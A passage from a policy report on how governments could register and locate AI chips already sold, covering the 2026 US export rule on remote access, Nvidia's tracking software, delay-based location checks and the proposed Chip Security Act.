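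China's published plans deal more with computing capacity than with hardware. In May 2025 its industry ministry set out a program to give public computing resources standard identifiers and connect them in a national network by 2028, mainly so that customers can find and rent spare capacity. China does not appear to have published a rule requiring every private owner to register individual chips. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips might be reluctant to register them even with their own government, in case the list leaks to US investigators.

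### Amnesty, purchase and subsidized hosting

An amnesty removes one good reason for owners to stay silent, which is that their purchase may have broken the law. After the *Haynes* case, Congress gave owners of unregistered machine guns and similar weapons 30 days in late 1968 to register them without fear of prosecution. For chips, an amnesty would mainly attract businesses that bought from a doubtful reseller without asking questions. Smugglers would gain little, because they could no longer send a declared chip to a forbidden buyer. The government also has to keep to the deadline, since owners who expect a second amnesty can wait for it.

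The government could instead buy old chips and destroy them. But if it paid $5,000 for an A100, which has about 0.31 H100e of computing power, the seller could put the money toward new B200s and end up with slightly more. At $37,000 each, B200s provide 0.34 H100e per $5,000. Buying old chips therefore makes sense only if new chips are registered immediately. The price is also hard to set. A price above the market rate would encourage people to import old chips to sell to the state, and a price below it would attract mostly broken ones. Broken chips may still be worth buying cheaply, because destroying them leaves the registrar with fewer chips to look for.

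Subsidized hosting would suit universities and small companies. The owner keeps the chips but moves them to a monitored facility that offers cheap space and power. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 16 H100s running all year use about 175,000 kilowatt-hours. Excluding cooling, that would cost about $14,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is under 3 percent of what the chips cost in 2025. Scher and colleagues would make the move compulsory above their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, while a subsidy might persuade smaller owners too. Owners with sensitive data may still refuse to put their machines in a building that government inspectors visit.

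### How earlier registers fared

Canada required owners to register every rifle and shotgun by the start of 2003, after decades in which most had changed hands without any central record. When Parliament abolished the requirement in 2012, the register contained about 7.8 million firearms, of which about 7 million were rifles and shotguns. The compliance rate depends on the estimate of how many guns existed. The Canadian government had estimated 7.9 million in the early 2000s, which would make the register almost complete. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, put the number at nearly 10 million in 2007, which would make it 78 percent complete. A chip registrar would also need a good estimate of how many chips exist to know what share had been registered.

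Cost and politics damaged Canada's long-gun register more than owners' refusal to comply did. In 1995 the justice department told Parliament that fees would cover all but $2 million of the program's cost. In December 2002 Canada's Auditor General reported that the program was expected to cost more than $1 billion by 2005. From 2006 a new government that opposed the register renewed an amnesty for unregistered long guns year after year, so owners had no reason to comply. Quebec later started its own register, and when its deadline passed in January 2019, owners had registered fewer than a quarter of the estimated 1.6 million long guns in the province.

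The US drone register had a much easier form. From December 21, 2015, hobbyists with a drone heavier than 250 grams had to register online for $5, and those who already owned one had until February 19, 2016. The Federal Aviation Administration refunded the fee for anyone who registered in the first 30 days, and nearly 300,000 people did. Nobody could say what share of owners this was. The register also couldn't have shown how many drones existed, because it listed people, and a hobbyist with five drones needed only one number. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for hobbyists because Congress had forbidden the agency to regulate model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December. The 2023 duty to report clusters also depended on a disputed reading of an older law. A chip statute that states the duty plainly would avoid this risk.

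The register of radioactive sources worked best. Since 2009, US hospitals, factories and other holders of the most dangerous sources have had to report each one by serial number to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They report every transfer by the end of the next working day and check their whole inventory once a year. The system covers more than 70,000 sources but only about 1,400 licensees. All of them already had a license that could be revoked, and regulators knew their addresses before the first report was due. A separate government program collects sources that nobody wants any more, and has taken in more than 40,000. A chip registrar could offer the same inducement.

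Large AI companies resemble the licensees, and small owners are more like Canada's gun owners. The following invented figures illustrate what a mixture of the two could produce in a country with 10 million H100e.

| Owners | Share of computing power | Share of it declared | H100e missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large companies | 90% | 99% | 90,000 |
| 300 medium-sized companies | 8% | 85% | 120,000 |
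| 2,000 small owners | 2% | 50% | 100,000 |

The register would contain 97 percent of the country's computing power. But if the missing share in the lower two rows comes from owners who never reply, only 55 percent of owners would have replied, and newspapers would probably call the register a failure. The 310,000 missing H100e are spread quite evenly over the three groups, so a registrar with a limited budget might find more chips by auditing ten carelessly kept inventories than by writing again to a thousand owners who ignored the first letter.

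## Using export law to reach chips already abroad

A country can enforce a law requiring owners to declare their chips only where its courts and inspectors can act. US export law reaches further because it applies to the chip, whoever owns it. The US government can set conditions on an H100 in Malaysia even if the owner has never dealt with an American company. In November 2026, BIS extended this power to how foreign data centers use their chips, including any they installed years earlier.

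### Why the law still applies after a sale

Goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) stay covered wherever they go. Under Part 734 of the regulations, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, goods made abroad are also covered if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts (the *de minimis* level) or are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software.

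The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to most AI chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. It covers a chip powerful enough to fall into a controlled category if either the chip or major equipment used by the plant that made it came directly from specified American technology or software. Advanced foundries depend on American machines and design software, so nearly all advanced AI chips meet this condition. The rule now applies to them in every country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip also stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

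People may then need a US license to export the chip, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it in-country, which means changing its end user or end use within one foreign country. The rules in force on the day of the transaction apply, even if they were different at the original sale. A Singapore company that bought an A100 in 2021, when it didn't need a license, would need one to send the chip to Shanghai today.

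Another provision, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to knowingly buy, store, use, finance or service an item involved in an export violation. A second or third buyer who knows that a server was smuggled therefore breaks US law too. In June 2026, BIS clarified that operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

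Violators risk a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison if they acted willfully. These penalties are much heavier than the $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act.

However, continuing to control a chip doesn't keep BIS informed about it. An owner who keeps the same chips in the same country for the same use normally has nothing to report. Companies must keep their export records, but usually for only five years. In early 2027, a seller may lawfully destroy its records of A100 exports from early 2022, unless a later transaction has restarted the five-year period.

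### What the November 2026 rule requires

Before the new rule, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently still rent one abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's leading importers of AI chips, and National Law Review attributes much of this to Chinese demand for rented computing power.

BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, concerns data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. Anyone who knows that AI chips are destined for such a data center needs a license to export, reexport or transfer them. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

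These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. Holland & Knight notes that the rule can also apply when a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

The part on changes of use matters most for the existing stock. If a data center starts providing this much computing power to such companies after it has received its chips, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain a license. BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer even though the chips do not move. The requirement applies even to holders who took no part in the original sale, such as second-hand buyers.

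Data centers that were already providing such access when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, if a customer rented 500 H100s before publication and asked for another 400 in December, the 90 days may not cover the additional chips.

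The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content for users of online shops and social media. An operator must file a report with BIS to claim this exemption.

Suppliers must investigate their customers' customers. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid responsibility by not asking questions. BIS expects suppliers to obtain a foreign data center's records of its customer checks. Katten explains that if the data center refuses, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier has to resolve that concern before shipping.

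When a sale needs no license, suppliers must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Because this duty began with the rule, someone who bought chips in 2024 received no such warning and may not know the rule applies to them.

### Five countries with stricter controls

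The rule also requires a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

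The license requirement also covers transfers within these countries. If one Malaysian company sells its old H100s to another, it now needs a license from BIS, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. This could give BIS a record of second-hand sales that it would otherwise never see. But a company probably needs no license to move its own servers from one building in Malaysia to another if the user and use stay the same, so the address BIS has from an approved sale could later be wrong.

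Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, which are due on the first business day of the following month. As National Law Review (2026) lists the required fields, they cover:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export category, product name and product code
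- TPP, quantity and date

The list has no field for serial numbers. The product code identifies only the model, so BIS could learn from the report that a supplier delivered 1,000 B200s in October but could not use it to recognize one of those chips in November.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced

The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule would have required a license to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for the closest US allies and for small quantities. For many other countries, BIS would have presumed approval until the country reached a cap. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and allied governments.

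The repeal also removed two special authorizations for data center companies. The broader one would have let companies build data centers in many countries without requesting a license each time. They would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). To prove they met the 75 percent requirement, companies would have needed a current inventory of their chips by country. BIS could have requested those inventories and used them as a large part of a register. The November 2026 reports cover individual transactions and do not include a running total of each company's chips by country.

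### A Malaysian data center with 2,000 H100s

Suppose that in 2024 a Malaysian-owned company bought 2,000 H100s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia was not yet on the license list, so the exporter needed no license to sell to an ordinary buyer there. The company now rents 1,000 of the chips to a local subsidiary of a Chinese group.

The computing power available to the subsidiary is:

*1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP*

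This exceeds the 12 million TPP limit, so the company needs a license. If the rental began before the rule was published, the company has until February 17, 2027, to get one. If the rental is new, the company needs the license before the rental begins. It could instead take back 243 chips, leaving 757 that provide 11.98 million TPP, just under the limit.

An older control complicates the 2024 purchase. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips go elsewhere. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered shipments to a data center whose primary remote user was Chinese, meaning a user with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power. The subsidiary in this example has exactly half, so it does not meet that threshold.

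| Chips rented to the subsidiary | TPP | Share of the site | License needed under section 744.24 | Over 50 percent under the 2023 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 11.98 million | 37.9% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 15.83 million | 50% | Yes | No |
| 1,001 | 15.85 million | 50.05% | Yes | Yes |

With 1,001 chips, BIS could treat the original sale as unlawful if the rental was already planned in 2024. At $28,200 per chip, the sale was worth about $56 million, so the maximum civil fine would be about $113 million. BIS tells companies that violated this control to disclose the violation voluntarily. But a company that applies for the new license has to describe its rental, and that description could be evidence of an old violation. Owners of smuggled chips face a similar problem with a domestic register, and BIS has announced no amnesty.

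The example would be harder to judge with two unrelated Chinese customers. If each rented 500 chips, neither would exceed 12 million TPP, but together they would. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access by "companies", while Katten writes of "a" company. Until BIS clarifies whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined, an operator would be wise to count all such customers' chips together.

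### What BIS would learn from the rule

BIS will receive information only when something triggers a duty to provide it.

| Source | What triggers it | Does it cover old chips? |
|---|---|---|
| License application | A controlled sale, move or change of use | Yes, if one of these happens |
| 90-day license application | Existing access above the limit | Yes, at that data center |
| Monthly report | A delivery to a US-headquartered company in one of the five countries | Only if someone transfers them |
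| Recommender system filing | An operator claims the exemption | Yes, at that data center |
| Supplier's customer records | BIS asks for them | Mostly new sales |
| Voluntary disclosure | A company reports its own violation | Yes |

In the Malaysian example, BIS would learn from a license application about the 1,000 rented chips and perhaps about the rest of the site. If the subsidiary rented only 700, the company could keep all 2,000 chips where they are without applying for a license.

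The rule therefore can't produce a count of the chips abroad. A total of the reports would leave out chips that stay where they are. Without serial numbers, it could also count other chips twice, once when a US company receives them and again when it sells them. The rule also doesn't require owners to report broken or scrapped chips.

BIS could get closer to a register without a new law. It can attach conditions to licenses, so it could require each applicant to list the serial number of every AI chip at its data center and update the list once a year. It could also require serial numbers in the monthly reports. It is accepting public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Exporters must produce their records on request, so BIS could ask Nvidia and the server makers for records of their foreign sales since 2022 before the oldest ones disappear. BIS did this for one customer in 2025,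 when it requested Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

These measures would work best in the five countries, where even domestic resales need a license. Elsewhere, BIS would have a list of first deliveries, and the list would become less accurate with each resale. BIS would also learn little about operators who ignored the rule unless an inspection, a supplier or an informant exposed them.

### Inspections abroad

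Export control officers, BIS employees posted to US embassies and consulates, do much of the checking abroad. In an end-use check, an official visits the recipient of an export to see whether the goods are there and are being used as the recipient declared. In the mid-2020s BIS had roughly a dozen of these officers, and CNAS reported that only one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS carried out somewhat more than 1,000 checks a year across all the products it controls. These figures predate the November 2026 rule, and BIS may have hired more officers since.

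If one officer needed two working days for each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers, including travel and paperwork, visiting them all once would take 110 working days, or about five months. The officer would have no time in those months for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

Even two days might not be enough for a careful inspection. If 20 of the 2,000 H100s in the example had gone to China, an inspector would need to check about 220 at random for a 90 percent chance of discovering that any were missing. Counting servers would be quicker, but dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case would be counted as real.

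BIS also needs the host government's consent to visit a company. Under a policy in place since 2022, if the government delays a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of recipients it cannot verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. This puts pressure on companies that want more American technology, but it doesn't reveal what happened to the chips they already have.

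### Chips the rule does not reach

The largest gap is in the United States, which had about three quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers. Section 744.24 covers only data centers abroad, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it.

Section 744.24 would probably also not cover a data center full of weaker chips such as the H20, whatever their combined computing power. The new rule left the technical definitions of controlled chips unchanged, as Greenberg Traurig notes, and these chips were designed to fall outside those definitions.

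US export law still applies to chips already in China, but it is much harder to enforce there. A smuggled H100 is still subject to the EAR, and a Chinese company that knowingly uses it violates US law. BIS can put the company on the Entity List or charge people who travel abroad, but it can't inspect the company's data center without the cooperation of the Chinese government, which has little reason to help the United States count Chinese computing power.

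BIS will know more about the chips it allows to be exported to China in future. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires exporters of some H200-class chips to show that the recipient screens its remote users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States. Their applications will give BIS sales figures, but won't cover the A100s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally before the controls changed.

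Chips designed and made in China are the hardest to include. BIS claims some authority over them because many come from plants that use American equipment. In May 2025 it warned in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance may discourage a bank in Singapore from installing the chips, but a Chinese buyer has little to fear from it.

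### Does BIS have the authority?

Some lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate remote access at all. For years, BIS advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when the new rule appeared.

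BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control a change in their end use. This argument is fairly strong when a Malaysian data center takes on a new Chinese customer. It is weaker when the customer was there before the rule, because the chips' end use has not changed. That may be why operators risk losing future exports under the 90-day provision. Most of them depend on access to new Nvidia chips, so they would probably comply even if they expected to win in court.

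They would also find it much harder to bring the kind of lawsuit that stopped the survey of cryptocurrency miners, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies.

The claim that remote access has been restricted since 2023 is easier to challenge. National Law Review calls it surprising, given BIS's earlier statements, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS's May 2025 guidance treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military or weapons use, but it did not ban every large rental. A data center that relied on that guidance would have a good argument against a fine. BIS would probably learn more about old chips by promising not to punish operators who come forward than by defending this interpretation.

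### Objections from companies and host countries

Operators also object to the practical burden. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to information about their customers' customers, and advises companies to prepare for interruptions to service. A data center may rent to a cloud company in Singapore that rents to hundreds of others, any of which could be working for a Chinese group. Because 12 million TPP is a large amount of computing power, an operator could concentrate on its biggest customers. That helps less if a Chinese group spreads its rentals among several intermediaries, and operators know least about customers who rent that way.

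Some customers may turn to Chinese chips to avoid American conditions. If enough of them do, the United States will know less about the world's computing power than it did before. The risk is small while Huawei has few chips to spare for export, but it increases with Huawei's production.

Host countries complain instead that a foreign agency is regulating business on their territory. The United States had this dispute with its allies in 1982, when President Reagan extended export controls to European companies that were using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honor the contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls within five months.

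Malaysia has responded more cooperatively, telling its data centers to follow the US rules. It depends on future chip deliveries, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing under US export controls. A government that cooperates under this pressure may take only the steps that US officials can see. Malaysia would have more reason to help if it got something useful in return, such as the list of chip buyers it requested on December 1. License applications and monthly reports will give BIS part of that list for new deliveries. Export control law keeps such information confidential, but the Commerce Department can release it if it decides doing so is in the national interest.

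## Checking remotely where an installed chip is

Owners state in their license applications where they keep their chips, but BIS has too few officers to visit more than a small share of the sites. A remote check can test the claim over the internet. The most widely proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a distant chip can't answer quickly.

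### How a delay check works

The check needs a server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with a secret cryptographic key. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip has that key.
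4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The second step is a form of attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves its identity and configuration. Without it, the delay would show only that some machine was nearby. The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The signal travels out and back, so only half the delay counts toward the distance. If a reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the limits are:

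*at the speed of light: 0.005 × 300,000 km per second ÷ 2 = 750 km*

*through optical fiber: 0.005 × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2 = 500 km*

The second figure is more realistic, but it assumes that ordinary fiber carries the signal the whole way. Some radio links are faster than fiber, so a regulator who needs proof should use 750 km. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because real connections take detours and messages wait in routers.

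An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make a chip in Shanghai look close to Kuala Lumpur. Long delays would also attract attention. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a chip whose possible locations cover most of the globe would be a warning sign.

Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds can be at most 1,800 km away, so it is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 750 km, but that doesn't prove it is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also in range. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing export controls than to maintaining a register that needs addresses. It is harder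 to use close to China. Taipei is only about 180 km from the Chinese coast, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about 1.2 milliseconds for the reply to rule out the mainland.

The time a chip takes to sign the number also increases the distance limit. If signing took 100 milliseconds, the limit would be 15,000 km even for a chip in the next room. The designer must either make signing very fast or prove that it always takes at least a certain time, which the landmark can then safely subtract.

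### Why not use GPS?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares the delay method with satellite and radio positioning. GPS can locate a device to within a few meters, while the delay method is accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use cell towers or wifi usually require an extra antenna on the chip.

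IAPS considers the delay method the most promising because it is harder to deceive and probably needs no new hardware. A capable government might still defeat it by controlling an unusually fast network or extracting a chip's key. IAPS thinks that combining the checks with a central chip registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state adversaries.

The published cost estimates are low, though they cover different systems. IAPS estimates that a software system aimed at smuggling would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting existing cloud servers could cost less, and a system limited to Southeast Asia would need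 fewer servers. Even the highest figure is close to the $11 million a year that CNAS estimated for its program of random physical inspections.

### Which chips already sold can answer

Nvidia's H100 has the necessary key. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small, built into the chip and difficult to remove. He thought Nvidia could add the location check by updating the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware.

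Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google as landmarks. Transformer's account of the demonstration gives no measured delays, so it shows that an H100 can take part in a check but not how precisely anyone could locate it. An IAPS case study of Japan and China uses real internet delays, but these measure network speed and don't include the time an AI chip takes to sign. A regulator would need published tests on working clusters, including the share of chips that failed even though their locations were reported truthfully, before treating a failed check as evidence.

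Older chips are less suitable. The A100 predates the attestation system that Nvidia introduced with the H100, and Nvidia's tracking software supports only the H100's generation (Hopper) and the two after it. The server around an A100 may have a security chip that can respond to a landmark, but the response would prove only the server's location, and the owner could have removed the A100s.

To locate chips from other designers, regulators would depend on the designers' own systems. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar system to locate its TPUs and protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google could presumably give a registrar its location records, but the registrar would have to trust Google's measurements. The US government has no comparable way to get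 records from Huawei.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centers. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program sends data about the hardware to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. It supports Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two.

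This excludes a large part of the existing stock from the stronger check. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about five Hoppers for every three Blackwells. Nvidia could perhaps extend attestation to Hoppers, since H100s have worked in demonstrations. For now, a Fleet Intelligence report about a Hopper is weaker evidence than one about a Blackwell.

Nvidia has described its abilities differently to different audiences. In 2025 it acknowledged that a system that transmits "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, it has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Both statements can be true, because customers know about Fleet Intelligence and install it themselves. Representative Bill Foster says that in private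 talks about tracking, Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The software was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

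On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. The software then covered about 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, or only around 1 percent of the AI chips Nvidia had sold since 2022. Nvidia has not given the neoclouds a deadline or explained how it will verify locations during audits. It has also not announced penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

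### Why installed chips are harder than new ones

A manufacturer can build a location check into a new chip's software and make the buyer accept it as a condition of sale. The owner of an installed chip has already paid and may have no reason to install an update that adds the check. Nvidia can press companies that want more chips, repairs or software support to install it, but a second-hand buyer who wants none of these can refuse, and an owner with smuggled chips would have a good reason to refuse.

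Some clusters have no internet connection, for example because they process military or medical data, so a landmark outside the building can't reach them. The operator could allow one narrow connection for the checks. The operator could instead put a landmark inside the building, but an inspector would then have to confirm that the landmark had not moved.

Missing replies are useful evidence only if nearly all honest owners take part. As a made-up example, suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips of one model and smugglers have diverted 3,000 of them, none of which replies.

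| Share of honest chips that answer | Silent chips | Smuggled share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 302,100 | 1% |
| 99% | 12,970 | 23% |

Investigators would have to look into about 100 silent chips to find one smuggled chip in the first case, and about four in the second. New chips could reach the higher rate quickly if enrollment came with the sale. Chips sold in 2023 may never reach it, because many have failed, have changed hands or are in servers whose operators rarely update anything.

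To check a chip's location remotely, the regulator also needs to know which chip it is looking for. For a new chip, the manufacturer can record the key, serial number and buyer together. For an old chip, the manufacturer may know the key and the first buyer but not the current owner. It is still valuable to learn that the chip has responded from an unexpected country, but if it responds from the expected one, the regulator still doesn't know who has it.

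### What the Chip Security Act requires

Congress is close to requiring some form of location checking for exported chips. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that congressional leaders had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the final version of the annual defense bill. People familiar with the talks told her that negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. The provisions described here come from the Act's June 2026 text, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

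The Act covers chips and computers in the main export control categories for AI hardware, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. It exempts ordinary central processors, network switches, and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. The Act would cover a chip such as the H20, which was designed to fall outside the export categories, only if the Commerce Department counted it as substantially similar.

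Exporters would have to protect each covered chip with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The Act lists several possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips
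- delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Microsoft might only have to certify the chips in its foreign data centers, while a small Malaysian reseller might need delay checks. This would save money where diversion is unlikely, but the resulting records would be hard to combine, because a company's statement that it can account for 10,000 chips is a different kind of evidence from 10,000 signed replies.

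The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on December 20, 2026.

| Time after enactment | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 18, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 16, 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | December 20, 2027 | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms |
| 2 years | December 20, 2028 | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
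| Up to 4 years | December 20, 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses |

The May 2025 version of the Act gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the longer deadlines and urges Commerce to act well before they expire. Petrie's view that software would suffice supports a faster schedule, at least for newer Nvidia chips. The longer schedule is easier to justify for companies that must check chips from several designers in many countries.

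Reporting duties weakened during the negotiations. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 required companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may" contain this duty, and companies would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it. If Commerce leaves the duty out, BIS might never see companies' records of chips that fail to respond.

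Violations would carry the same penalties as other breaches of export control law. Commerce could waive any of the requirements if it found that they burdened US competitiveness too heavily and that its other powers could not deal with foreign chips outside the Act. It would have to give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before the waiver.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the March version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The budget office expects them to write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It does not include inspections abroad among their tasks, so companies would probably have to conduct or pay for most audits.

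### Does the Act reach chips already sold?

The main requirement applies to a chip "that is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred", with no exemption for chips made or first sold before enactment. A Singapore company that bought H100s in 2024 and sells them to a Thai company in 2028 would therefore need a mechanism for them. The requirement doesn't apply if the Singapore company keeps the chips where they are and uses them as before.

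A change of customers alone might trigger it. Since November 2026, BIS has treated some rentals to Chinese companies as in-country transfers, even when the hardware stays in place. If BIS reads the Act the same way, a data center that took on such a customer could need both a license and a security mechanism for old chips.

Another provision goes further by allowing Commerce to verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been" exported and to keep a record of covered chips with their location and current user. This wording could include chips sold years ago, and the record would in effect be a register of AI chips abroad. However, the power to demand information for the record covers people involved with a chip "being" exported or transferred, so someone who bought chips in 2023 could argue that it doesn't apply to them because nobody is exporting the chips now. Congress could settle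 the question by adding "or previously exported".

Commerce is also not required to keep the record. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that it should be, because the record could later help inspectors verify a treaty. That seems right, but even a complete record would leave out most of the world's computing power, since the Act does not apply to chips in the United States.

The gap left by chips sold before the rule starts will shrink as a share of total computing power. If that total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, these chips will make up about 38 percent of it one year after the rule starts and 15 percent after two years, ignoring retirements. The gap will still be larger in absolute terms than today's entire stock, because factories will add another year's output before December 2027.

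### The dispute over back doors

Opponents of compulsory tracking compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government design that gave investigators a way to read encrypted communications. Anyone who discovers a backdoor built into a device can use it. The Clipper Chip failed commercially, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass its surveillance feature while keeping the encryption.

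Supporters reply that a delay check gives no one access to the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about the customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". The landmark receives a signature and measures a delay. IAPS also stresses that its proposal lets owners make a claim that others can verify, but doesn't let outsiders monitor a chip on their own initiative.

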